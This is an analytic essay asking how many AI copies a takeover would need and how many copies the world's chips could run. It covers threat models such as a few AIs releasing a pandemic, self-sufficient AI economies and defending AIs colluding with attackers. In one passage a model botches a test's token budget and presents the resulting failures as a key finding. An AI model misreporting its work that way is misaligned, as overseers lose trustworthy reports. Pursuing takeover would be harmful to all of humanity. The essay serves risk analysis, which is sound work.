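# How Many AI Copies Would Be Enough to Threaten a Takeover?

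## The argument from scarce compute and the number it depends on

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems seize power over humanity. Researchers who take the possibility seriously disagree about how soon it could happen, partly over hardware. Every running copy of an AI model occupies specialised chips, and the world has a limited stock of them. Some people conclude that for some years there will be too few copies to overpower eight billion humans, whatever goals the copies might have. This is the compute-scarcity argument ("compute" means computing power).

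The argument depends on how many AI copies would be enough to threaten a takeover. Published answers range from one or a few to roughly as many as there are people. Scarce compute might provide years of protection if the high answers are right, but none if the low ones are.

The number of copies needed depends first on what counts as a takeover. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales uses the word for AI systems actively seizing power and thereby disempowering humanity. This excludes a group using AI to seize power for itself, and a world that slowly grows too complex for humans to steer. Bales distinguishes three kinds of disempowerment: domination, which is illegitimate AI power over what people do; incapacitation, which is the loss of people's ability to build a decent daily life, with food, shelter and social ties; and disenfranchisement, which is the loss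 of human influence over where civilisation goes. Bales concludes that the most radical forms would require extremely strong AI systems, so more radical takeovers presumably need more copies. The compute-scarcity argument concerns AI gaining power over humanity that humans cannot take back. A seizure that people could reverse within weeks would be grave, but it would not count as a takeover in this sense.

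### The premises

Laid out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. AI systems could take over only with many capable copies working together.
2. Every copy needs chips to run on.
3. Chips are scarce, and the supply grows at a limited pace.
4. Therefore humanity is safe from takeover until the copies under hostile control reach the number that a takeover requires.

AI copies need chips to run. A developer uses a great deal of computing power once, to train a model, and then more whenever the model runs, which is called inference. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Toby Ord describes the number of copies that a developer can run at once as "a key parameter for AI governance", because it affects how much impact a new model can have on the day it is ready. Ord also explains why this number might fall. Reasoning models get better answers by doing more inference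 on each task, and if a model needs a hundred times as much, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks. The first human-level systems might then cost more to run than it costs to employ people for the same work, which would leave some time to study the systems before they transformed society. This reasoning is close to the compute-scarcity argument that if copies are expensive to run, there will be few of them, and they will be able to do only so much at first. But Ord does not claim that this would rule out a takeover.

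The scarcity of chips is a matter of degree. Computing power is usually measured in H100-equivalents, with one unit equal to the power of an Nvidia H100, a widely used data-centre chip. The research group Epoch AI counted more than 15 million of these worldwide in data from January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). That stock can't be multiplied overnight because construction is slow. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a significant upgrade to a chip factory takes about two years, and Meta's planned Hyperion data centre has a lead time of four to five years. Computing power can still grow quickly, because many projects are under way at once. OpenAI's roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, reaching about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's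 *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

Efficiency gains can also let existing chips run more copies. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* argues that a shortage would push AI companies to look for cheaper ways to serve their models, and that efficiency is already improving fast enough for future small models to match today's best.

Most of the dispute is over whether a takeover needs many copies at all. Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, recaps the older case for worry, which involves a system vastly more intelligent than any human that could hack software across the world, manipulate people and design new weapons. Such a system would not need many copies, so scarce chips would protect humanity only if there were too few to run it at all. The argument from scarce compute is stronger for AIs of roughly human ability, which would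 need large numbers to win.

### Counting copies

A copy is one running instance of a trained model. Copies don't correspond one-to-one with chips, since many copies can share a chip and a large model can run across several. Bales notes that it is unclear how to tell one AI system from another, and so how to count them. A thousand conversations might be a thousand systems or a thousand threads of one system. The distinction hardly matters for a calculation about chips, because each thread uses computing power either way.

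Speed matters more. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a leading AI company, expects that the resources used to train a model will be able to run millions of instances of it, each able to act independently and working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. A copy that thinks fifty times as fast as a person and never sleeps is more than one worker. So it makes sense to use human-equivalents to state the threshold above which a takeover attempt would be a credible threat. One human-equivalent is the AI output that matches one person's eight-hour working day, on tasks the AI can do.

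The calculation needs two more units. A token is the piece of text that a language model reads or writes at one step, about three quarters of an English word. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a chip, and FLOP/s is the number of operations per second. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) rates the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, which is about 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s. With more precise 16-bit numbers the chip manages about half of that, so 10^15 is a convenient round figure. The number of copies is then a simple division:

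**copies = available computing power ÷ computing power per copy**

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had 1.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A developer with slightly fewer, one million, would have 10^21 FLOP/s of compute, at 10^15 FLOP/s per chip. If its model needs 10^12 FLOP to produce a token and each copy produces 100 tokens per second, each copy uses 10^14 FLOP/s, or a tenth of a chip, so the developer can run 10 million copies.

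That figure is a ceiling, because real chips fall short of their rated speed and developers need some of them for other work. OpenAI divided its computing power roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025, and the same split here would leave 5 million copies. If the model needs a hundred times as much inference to perform well, as in Ord's example, the 10 million copies become 100,000. If the model spread beyond its developer to all 15 million H100-equivalents in the world, there could be 150 million copies. Estimates of supply differ mostly because they assume different amounts of available compute and different amounts of compute per copy.

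How long scarce compute offers protection depends on how many copies a takeover requires, which we can't learn from the scarcity of chips or even from an exact count of copies. Suppose, for simplicity, that all 10 million copies turned hostile. If 1,000 are enough for a takeover, the protection ended before the developer bought most of its chips. If a takeover requires a billion, the stock of chips has to grow a hundredfold, which would take a little over three years at OpenAI's recent pace of fourfold growth a year.

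### Four meanings of "enough"

People who propose a threshold are often answering different questions.

In a Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky says humans would face a civilisation-level problem if something with human-like skills wanted to disempower them and had a population about as large as theirs or larger. That many AIs, in the billions, would be sufficient to put humans in trouble. But the compute-scarcity argument needs a necessary condition, a number below which an attempt would fail, and Karnofsky's reasoning does not supply one. The billions figure is therefore less reassuring than it looks. Human conquerors and coup plotters have often been far fewer than the people they came to rule.

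A much smaller population might be enough to speed up AI research. The danger would then come from the better or cheaper AI systems that these copies designed. Their number should therefore be compared with the number of AI researchers, who are a tiny part of the human workforce. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario of very rapid AI progress, estimates that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed on 6% of its computing power. Those copies would already be superintelligent, so the estimate describes a late stage, and it assumes large gains in efficiency. Still, a company could have enough copies to speed up research while their total number looked harmless next to the world's population. Better algorithms would then let the same chips run more copies, so the protection from scarce compute would shrink faster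 than chip production alone would suggest.

The lowest numbers come from asking how many copies could carry out one decisive plan. Steven Byrnes, in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), considers AIs that can do innovative science at the level of the mathematician John von Neumann, and thinks that one or a few of them could probably arrange the manufacture and release of a new deadly pandemic. If so, the threshold is in single figures and chip supply is hardly an obstacle. It is less clear whether the result would be a takeover. A plague that killed most people would also kill those who run the power stations and make replacement chips, so an AI that wanted lasting power would have reason to wait until it no longer needed them. Byrnes raises this problem too. The few copies needed to release a pandemic may be too few to run what remains afterward.

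The last question is how many copies it would take to keep an economy going without humans. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, proposed this milestone in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026 and called it self-sufficient AI. She defined it as a population of AI systems, with the mines, factories, power plants and robots to support them, that could go on copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. AIs would have to reach that point before they could kill everyone without also destroying themselves. Cotra adds that they might take over earlier and keep control while still depending on people for physical work, so self-sufficiency is probably too high a bar for takeover.

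This threshold is measured in bodies, human or robotic, rather than in minds like the others, and estimates of it are loose. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra suggested that an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of bodies, of which perhaps only thousands would have to be human. Lee thought that tens of millions of people would have to stay on, because mines, forests and telephone poles are spread across the world and each needs someone nearby to do the work that machines cannot. They disagree mostly about robots, and scarce chips may not be what holds the AIs back here. Chips could be the limit if minds turned out to need a very large amount of compute. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* gives an extreme case in which every robot needs 10,000 high-end graphics chips to control it. A few surviving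 robots could not then rebuild an industrial base from salvage, though they might if one chip per robot were enough.

### Ability and opposition

The number of copies matters little until the copies are capable enough, because a plan will still fail if every copy fails at the same step. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, a forum post, discusses how many copies existing hardware could run. One commenter agreed that a billion simultaneous copies of GPT-5 would change the world, but did not expect them to add up to a single coherent superintelligence.

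Making each copy more capable can also use chips that could otherwise run more copies. Forethought published Ord's rule of thumb that a tenfold increase in inference has about the same effect as a fivefold increase in the computing power used for the first and largest stage of training. Giving each copy a hundred times more inference would therefore be like scaling up that stage about 25 times, but the same chips could run only 1% as many copies. Extra inference helps more with mathematics and programming than with tasks that rely on intuition, and many methods of using it stop helping beyond some point. Within those limits, an AI attempting a takeover could choose how many copies to give up to make the rest more capable.

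Bales expects that humans under attack would use whatever AIs they still controlled, and that even less sophisticated ones might narrow the gap. On that view, the attackers need enough copies to beat the defenders' AIs. Byrnes disagrees, at least for plans like the pandemic, because whether an AI can make a plague depends mainly on its absolute ability. Byrnes also doubts that governments and companies with powerful AIs would use them to make the world resilient in time, given how little they have done about dangerous virus research.

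An absolute threshold and a relative one give different results as the chip supply grows. Suppose that hostile AIs control 1% of the 10 million copies in the example, so that 100,000 face 9.9 million. After a fourfold expansion, 400,000 face 39.6 million. The hostile AIs have now passed an absolute threshold of 300,000, but they are still 1% of the total. A relative threshold therefore makes the argument for protection much stronger, provided that the 39.6 million stay on the human side. Karnofsky worries that most of them might not. If the AIs that people relied on for help were coordinating with the attackers, every chip the defenders bought would strengthen the attackers.

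## Converting AI output into human workers

A stock of chips can perform a certain number of operations a day, and a model running on it can write a certain number of tokens. Translating either figure into a number of human workers requires a conversion rate, which is the amount of computation or text that counts as one person's working day. The choice of rate can change the estimate several hundredfold.

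People have based the conversion rate on the computation in a human brain, the speed at which humans think, and the number of tokens a model uses to do work that takes a human an hour. In 2025 Epoch AI applied all three methods to OpenAI, whose main model was then GPT-5, and got a median estimate of 7 million human-equivalents, or "digital workers". The group called this a speculative, back-of-the-envelope calculation, but its steps show where the large uncertainties come in.

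### OpenAI's output in a day

Epoch AI estimated GPT-5's daily tokens in two ways, one of which starts with the number of chips. Working from press reports, it estimated that OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in total and assumed that 44% of them, or roughly 480,000, were running inference. At their rated 8-bit speed, that many chips could do about 8 × 10^25 FLOP a day. Epoch AI assumed that they would reach only 5% to 30% of this during inference, partly because they have to wait for data from memory, which leaves around 10^25 FLOP a day.

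A language model does about two floating-point operations (FLOP) per token for every parameter in use. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and many models use only some of them for any one token. Epoch AI guessed that GPT-5 uses between 50 billion and 300 billion parameters per token, so each token takes about 100 billion to 600 billion FLOP. At that rate, 10^25 FLOP a day would produce 17 trillion to 100 trillion tokens a day.

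Usage figures give a similar estimate. ChatGPT handled about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, nearly six times as many as a year earlier, and at that growth rate it would have reached 4 billion by September. If the average message is 4,000 tokens long, that makes 16 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI added a quarter for customers who send requests to the model from their own software, for a total of 20 trillion.

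The two estimates agree, but the hardware estimate has such a wide range that they probably would have agreed anyway. Epoch AI combined them to get a median of 19 trillion tokens a day. As a rough check, Google's models reportedly processed 980 trillion tokens in July 2025, or a little over 30 trillion a day.

### Brain computation

Another method leaves tokens out and divides the computing power by that of a human brain. The main difficulty is estimating the brain's computing power. In a 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to do tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software, which he said might be very hard to create.

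At that rate, a brain running for 24 hours uses 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP. OpenAI's 10^25 FLOP a day would therefore run about 116,000 brains, which Epoch AI rounds to 100,000. Because these brains run around the clock, each supplies three human-equivalents, giving a total of about 350,000 to compare with the other methods.

Byrnes thinks 10^14 FLOP/s is a better guess for the brain, which would raise the total to 3.5 million. Other researchers' estimates are close to Carlsmith's figure or slightly above it. The estimates mostly concern the electrical signals that neurons exchange from second to second. Slower changes, such as those in a cell's proteins, are complicated but add little to the number of operations per second. Byrnes argues that they affect how hard a brain is to imitate more than how much computing power the imitation would need.

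The method's main weakness is Carlsmith's condition about software. The brain's computation suggests how much computing power might be enough for a mind like ours, but nobody has written the program that would use it. Byrnes's lower figure doesn't apply to GPT-5 either, because Byrnes expects the AI that finally matches people to be something other than a language model.

### Speed of thought

Language models work in tokens, so their output can be compared with a human activity measured in words. Thinking is a better choice than speaking or writing, because people think much more than they say or write down. Epoch AI used a thinking speed of about 380 words a minute. Over an eight-hour day, that makes 182,400 words, or about 240,000 tokens at three quarters of a word per token.

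With 19 trillion tokens a day, OpenAI would then have had about 80 million workers.

Other measures of how many words a person gets through per minute give quite different totals. Using the average reading speed, around 238 words a minute, the 80 million becomes 125 million. Using the average typing speed, 52 words a minute, it becomes about 570 million. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, put a person's internal monologue at 100 tokens a minute, which would make it nearly 400 million. Tom Davidson's figure of 10 tokens a second is close to Epoch AI's rate, which works out at 8.4. None of these is obviously the right rate for human thought, and a good deal of thought isn't in words.

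A bigger problem is that the calculation assumes a GPT-5 token is worth as much as a token of human thought. For this reason, Epoch AI would not rely on the 80 million figure alone.

### Tokens used per task

The remaining method is based on how many tokens an AI uses to complete a task that takes a human a known amount of time. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, gives them software tasks of this kind, such as debugging a program that would take a programmer an hour. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a one-hour task. An eight-hour workday would therefore take 800,000 to 8 million tokens, so 19 trillion tokens a day would amount to between 2.4 million and 24 million workers.

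This is the most convincing of the three methods for the work it covers. The token count includes all the false starts and repeated checks, so the method doesn't require guessing what a token of machine reasoning is worth. But all the tasks are software tasks. GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than a human translator's thinking time would suggest, so a conversion rate based on debugging would underestimate how many human translators its output equals.

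The rate also applies only to a particular model at a particular time. O’Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 wrote 275 million tokens over nine sets of tests, almost four times the median for competing systems. The tests cost an average of $26.54 per task, at $40 per million output tokens, so the model averaged at most about 660,000 output tokens per task. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promises better results on demanding work with fewer output tokens. If one model needs four times as many tokens per task as another, the same chips can do the work of only a quarter as many people.

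The rate may also become harder to update. METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

### The combined figure

Epoch AI combined speed of thought with tokens per task because it did not know how many tokens of human thought one GPT-5 token is worth. The combined estimate has a median of 7 million workers and a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The median is near the middle of the range from the software tasks, at about three times the bottom and a third of the top. The estimate of 80 million from speed of thought seems to have widened the interval more than it moved the median.

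| Method | One human working day | OpenAI's human-equivalents in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Brain computation, 10^15 FLOP/s | 2.9 × 10^19 FLOP | 350,000 (or about 100,000 brains running nonstop) |
| Brain computation, 10^14 FLOP/s | 2.9 × 10^18 FLOP | 3.5 million |
| Speed of thought | 240,000 tokens | 80 million |
| Tokens used per task | 0.8 to 8 million tokens | 2.4 to 24 million |
| Epoch AI's combination | a mix of the two token rates | 7 million (400,000 to 300 million) |

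The top of the interval is 750 times the bottom. Arguments about takeover that use the 7 million figure should also include the interval, because a threshold of 5 million would be above the bottom of it and far below the top.

### Why the methods disagree

Some of the disagreement comes only from differences in how the estimates are calculated. Epoch AI describes the brain-based figure as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but the two figures, 100,000 and 7 million, differ by a factor of 70. Counting the brains' output in eight-hour days, as the token methods do, reduces the gap to about 20. Using Byrnes's figure for the brain then reduces it to a factor of two, which is negligible in a calculation this rough.

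A copy of GPT-5 that produces tokens at the speed of human thought uses between 8 × 10^11 and 5 × 10^12 FLOP/s. If Carlsmith's figure is right, though, that is 200 to 1,200 times less than the brain, so the same hardware supports far more copies than brains.

The brain may be a poor standard, because it spends most of its effort on tasks irrelevant to office work, like keeping a body upright and recognising faces. In that case, token counts are the better guide, and the AIs that could threaten a takeover might need about as little computing power per copy as GPT-5. Alternatively, GPT-5 may have needed so little because it was less capable than a person, and a system that could do everything people do would need far more. The first such systems would then be much scarcer than the token methods suggest, possibly by a factor of hundreds, and the compute-scarcity argument would be correspondingly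 stronger.

The second reading is hard to dismiss while models still fail at ordinary jobs. But efficiency gains limit how long it would matter, because a system that needs as much computing power as a brain when it first appears may soon need less.

The two token methods disagree because GPT-5 used 3 to 33 times as many tokens as a person to get the same result. A person's thinking in a working day is equivalent to roughly 240,000 tokens, while GPT-5 used 800,000 to 8 million on a day's worth of software tasks.

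### Capabilities per token

That ratio is called capabilities per token and is the amount of useful work in one of the model's tokens, compared with a token of human thought. If a model needs as many tokens as a person would think, the value is 1. If it needs 1,000 times as many, because it has to correct its mistakes or keeps working on the wrong part of the problem, the value is 0.001. For GPT-5 on METR's tasks, the value was between 0.03 and 0.3.

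The adjustment is easy to get backwards. A version of the formula in circulation online puts the factor below the division line, next to the computing power that each AI needs:

compute ÷ (inference per AI × capabilities per token) = number of AIs

This can't be right. With a value of 0.03, the 80 million workers from the speed-of-thought method would become 2.7 billion, so the clumsier a model was, the larger its workforce would be. The explanation that goes with the formula requires the opposite, and the totals published with it do fall when the factor falls, so the slip is probably only in the notation. The factor has to multiply the result:

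**human-equivalents = (available computing power ÷ computing power per copy at human thinking speed) × capabilities per token**

The 80 million then becomes 2.4 million if the factor is 0.03 and 24 million if it is 0.3, which is the range from the software tasks. Converting by speed of thought is the same calculation as converting by tokens per task, except that it sets the factor to 1 instead of measuring it.

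A single value for a whole model can also be misleading, because no model is equally good at everything. A model's value may be above 1 for translation and far below 1 for planning a project. The usual suggestion is to average the values across tasks and consider a model generally human-level when the average is about 1.

But a job requires all of its parts. Suppose that half of someone's day is translation, at which the model's value is 2, and the other half is planning, at which it is 0.01. Each half of the day is worth 120,000 tokens of human thought, so the model needs 60,000 tokens for the translation and 12 million for the planning. The total is about 50 times as many tokens as the person thinks in a day, and almost all of it comes from planning, the part the model does worst. The model's value for the whole job is therefore about 0.02. The simple average of the two values is just over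 1, which would wrongly suggest that the model is a full replacement.

### Whether a copy can replace a worker

For some tasks, capabilities per token is zero. Epoch AI stresses that humans can do many tasks at which the models of 2025 failed however much computing power they used. The figure of 7 million people covers only the tasks that GPT-5 could already do, so OpenAI could not have used the model to do the jobs of 7 million people.

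The Remote Labor Index tests AI on real freelance projects in fields from architecture and animation to data analysis. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that human evaluators compare each piece of AI work with what a paid professional delivered, and count the projects on which the AI did at least as well. GPT-5 met that standard on 1.7% of the projects. Seven million human-equivalents of GPT-5 would mostly have failed at the same projects as a single copy. The center reports that the newest models automate substantially more of this work than their predecessors.

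AI models still don't match employees. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its staff. The six included Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch's general index of AI capabilities.

An earlier round in October, which used the previous versions of those models, shows more of what goes wrong. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that six models received 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and experiment planning. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task without human help. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, satisfied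 65% of the criteria that a human's work would have to meet.

A 65% score does not make a model equal to 65% of a worker, because every task would have been sent back if a person had handed it in, and somebody would have had to find and fix each fault. The models may also have earned the easier points. They did best on coding and data analysis, where the task is clear, and worst where they had to use judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too small a token budget, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

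The test is strict in some ways, since people often have to revise their first drafts too, and a new employee can ask a colleague what is wanted. Eleven tasks from one research group are also a small sample of the work people do. But the token-budget mistake is more serious than a rough draft, because a company that relied on the result would believe something false. A human employee who regularly made such mistakes would not be worth a full salary, however fast they worked.

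OpenAI has measured how well its agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) do research, the work where they are probably most useful. The November instalment of its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, points out that the agents succeeded at 79% of the checks on training runs but failed at 75% of the complex coding tasks for inference systems. Researchers had chosen which tasks to hand over, so the success rate for everything a researcher does is likely to be lower.

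The effect of a 46% success rate on the number of workers depends on whether failures are easy to spot. If they are, and if every attempt has the same chance of success, an agent needs 2.2 attempts on average for each success. This would reduce the estimate from 7 million workers to about 3 million, a small correction compared with the existing uncertainty.

If nobody notices the failures, a project of ten such tasks, each depending on the one before, would succeed about once in 2,400 tries. This is more of a concern because better models' failures are harder to notice. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes a set of 91 tasks, of which Claude Fable 5, the leader at the time, fully solved 3%. Weaker models missed files or produced unusable results, which anyone would notice. Stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details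 that could only be found by comparing several sources. A second copy checking the first may well miss the same details.

OpenAI's spending on its agents provides another check on the conversion. At GPT-5's price of $10 per million tokens, a human-equivalent day of software work cost between $8 and $80. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices in the November figures, which would be the output of 30 to 300 workers at the 2025 rate. The heaviest users ran up bills of $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen, enough for 290 to 2,900 workers. Newer models can cost several times as much per token, so the real numbers would be lower, but even a tenth of them would give the median researcher the equivalent of 3 to 30 workers.

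In the September instalment of *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also wrote that people still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue. The agents write a great deal of code and run many experiments, which OpenAI believes speeds up its research. By token count, their output is worth many human days, but they don't amount to a research department that could run without people.

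Some observers are more impressed. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls Fable 5.2 "almost" an artificial general intelligence, which he defines as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He notes that this definition leaves out most actual jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many, and that the model is still much worse than people at important parts of many tasks. His view is still consistent with the employee tests, because a model can be an expert at most parts of a job and be unable to do the job as a whole.

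Some parts of a takeover attempt would also require judgement that current models lack, so it is risky to compare today's human-equivalents with a threshold based on numbers of people. A million human-equivalents of GPT-5 could do a million days' worth of work, but only on tasks that GPT-5 was good at, whereas an army of a million soldiers can plan, improvise and notice when something has gone wrong.

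The count also understates what AIs could do. Epoch AI expects AIs to become able to do tasks that no human could, and one human-equivalent of such work has no clear meaning. Copies could also share what they learn, so a skill learned by one would soon be available to all.

AI models are gaining the missing abilities one task at a time. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from their test because Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. Once a model meets the standard for a task, every copy of it does too. A country that lacks engineers needs years to train them, but once a company's model is good enough at the last missing part of a job, the company could have as many workers for that job as its chips can run.

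## How many copies the available chips could run

The number of copies a company could run depends on which chips it can use. People have based estimates on the chips used to train the model, on all the chips one company owns or rents, and on the world's entire stock. The training chips can be a few percent of a company's total, and even a very large total is a small part of the world's stock. Estimates that assume the same computing power per copy can therefore differ by a factor of hundreds.

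### The cluster that trained the model

In a post on Planned Obsolescence, Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, made an early estimate of how many copies OpenAI could run of GPT-4, its leading model in 2023. Once training ends, a developer can use the same chips to run the model, so the size of the training run roughly indicates how much computing power the developer has for running copies.

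Davidson estimated that GPT-4's training used 3 × 10^25 FLOP and assumed it took 115 days, or about 10 million seconds. On those figures, the cluster ran at about 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s.

He also needed the cost of a token, which depends on the number of parameters, and OpenAI had not published that. A rule of thumb called Chinchilla scaling holds that developers get the best model for a given amount of computing power if they train it on about 20 tokens per parameter. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so a model with N parameters needs 6 × N × 20N, or 120N², operations. If that equals 3 × 10^25, N is about 500 billion. At two operations per parameter, running the model costs 10^12 FLOP per token. Davidson allowed each copy 10 tokens a second:

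**3 × 10^18 FLOP/s ÷ 10^12 FLOP per token ÷ 10 tokens per second = 300,000 copies**

These copies would run day and night, slightly faster than Epoch AI's rate for human thought. A GPT-4 token was worth less than a token of human thought, but if the two were worth the same, the copies would amount to about 1.1 million human-equivalents.

GPT-4 probably took less compute to run than Davidson assumed. Outside observers came to believe that it had 1.76 trillion parameters but used perhaps a tenth of them per token. That would cut the compute per token to about 3.5 × 10^11 FLOP and raise the number of copies to 860,000. However, a chip usually performs fewer operations per second when running a model than when training one, which would lower that number.

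Davidson assumed that each later generation of models would have ten times the parameters and ten times the training data. Training would then take a hundred times as much computing power, but each token would take only ten times as much, so the cluster could run ten times as many copies with each generation, reaching 3 million for GPT-5 and 30 million for GPT-6. In fact, the computing power needed per token hardly rose. Even the top of Epoch AI's range for GPT-5's parameters per token is below Davidson's figure for GPT-4.

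Estimates for 2030 depend heavily on what happens to this cost. Suppose that a developer trains a model with 2 × 10^29 FLOP, about ten thousand times as much as GPT-4 needed, over 100 days. The cluster then does 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP/s. At 10 tokens a second per copy, the main assumptions give these results:

| Assumption about running costs | Copies on the 2030 cluster |
|---|---|
| A token's cost rises in step with training compute, from GPT-3's level | 10,000 |
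| A copy needs as much as a human brain, 10^15 FLOP/s | 23 million |
| The model is 100 times the size of GPT-4 | 26 million |
| A token costs no more than it did with GPT-4 | 8.6 billion |

The lowest figure is the least believable because it depends on a fixed ratio between the computation needed to train a model and the computation needed to write one token. That ratio was about 900 billion for GPT-3 and at least six times as high for GPT-4. If it always stayed at GPT-3's level, any cluster that trained its model in 100 days could write about 104,000 tokens a second, regardless of the cluster's size.

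The estimate of 26 million copies is based on the number of chips. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* projected enough manufacturing capacity for about 100 million H100-equivalents to be available for training by 2030, with a range from 20 million to 400 million. An H100 running GPT-4 can generate roughly 256 tokens a second, so it might generate 2.6 with a model a hundred times as large. Better memory in future chips could raise the total to 87 million copies. Davidson's rule that parameters and data grow together gives 28 million, close to the first figure because it also implies a model about a hundred times larger.

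The 8.6 billion estimate is based on OpenAI's usage in 2024. With about 26 million daily users, each making 15 requests a day and getting 2,000 tokens per answer, ChatGPT would have been producing 9 million tokens a second, three times what Davidson's cluster could have produced. Multiplying that rate by the growth in training compute gives the figure in the table.

These totals don't include the adjustment for capabilities per token. If that adjustment is 0.001, 26 million copies would do the work of 26,000. Forecasters who try all of these methods tend to estimate between tens of thousands and hundreds of millions of human-equivalents for the first generally capable AI, with most methods giving numbers nearer the top of that range.

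The size of a training cluster has also become a poor guide to how many copies of a model a developer can run. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP over 100 days needs about 12,000 H100-equivalents at full speed, or perhaps 30,000 in practice. A company with a million such chips could train the model on 3% of them and then run it on all of them.

### One company's fleet

Leopold Aschenbrenner used the larger base in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected that when the first AI able to do any remote job appeared, companies would have enough chips to run perhaps 100 million human-equivalents, soon at ten times human speed or more. His main assumption was that running costs would stay flat, because the price customers paid had not risen between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

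The number also depends on Aschenbrenner's assumption that humans think at 100 tokens a minute. One hundred million copies running around the clock at that rate would produce about 14 trillion tokens a day, less than Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2025. By his measure, a single company passed 100 million human-equivalents with GPT-5, a model that could not replace most employees. His forecast of the token supply has held up well, but he overestimated how much human work each token could replace.

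Epoch AI's more cautious total for OpenAI, 7 million human-equivalents, is now out of date because OpenAI has more chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's fleet grew from 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025. This excludes the chips Microsoft and Amazon use to run OpenAI's models for their own customers, which might add a quarter to the total. Epoch AI expected roughly another fourfold increase in 2026.

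The estimate of 7 million human-equivalents assumed a fleet of 1.1 million H100-equivalents, with 44% of it running models. Under the same assumptions, a fleet of 6.8 million would support about 43 million, or close to 100 million if OpenAI stopped its research and used every chip to run copies. These figures assume that each token takes as much compute, and each task as many tokens, as with GPT-5, but newer models differ in both respects. The wide interval around the original estimate would also grow in proportion.

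### The world's chips

Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but some were still in crates or half-built data centres. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were working at that point if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six. OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the working capacity. The five developers with the most computing power (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs of Google and Meta) probably used less than half in total. The rest ran smaller developers' models, image and video generators, biological research and the systems that choose what people see on social media.

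In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated how much text a large part of this stock could produce. It took the 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, which account for about 40% of the world's AI computing power, and assumed they were all running Kimi K2.6. This Chinese model has a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token. Anyone can download it, so outsiders know how it works, and it scores close to GPT-5 on Epoch AI's general index of capabilities.

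A model answers a request in two stages. It first reads the whole request and stores intermediate results for every token in a cache. This stage is mostly arithmetic, because the chips can process all the tokens together. The model then writes the answer one token at a time, which mostly involves moving data because the chips must fetch the model's parameters, about 500 gigabytes, and the cache for each new token.

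Nvidia's chips work in racks of 72. A GB200 rack needs just under a millisecond to fetch the parameters, and one fetch can serve hundreds of users, so the rack writes more text in total when many people share it. Suppose that B users each send 8,000 tokens and receive 1,000. Fetching data for all of them takes 869 + 0.5B milliseconds and the arithmetic takes 1.5B milliseconds. The rack can do both at once, so the total is whichever takes longer:

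**time per batch = the larger of 1.5B and 869 + 0.5B milliseconds**

With 100 users, the rack takes 919 milliseconds to write 100,000 tokens, and memory limits its speed. With 869 users, fetching from memory and doing the arithmetic take equally long, and the rack writes 869,000 tokens in 1.3 seconds, about six times as many per second. Adding more users doesn't raise that rate, because the arithmetic then takes longer than the fetching.

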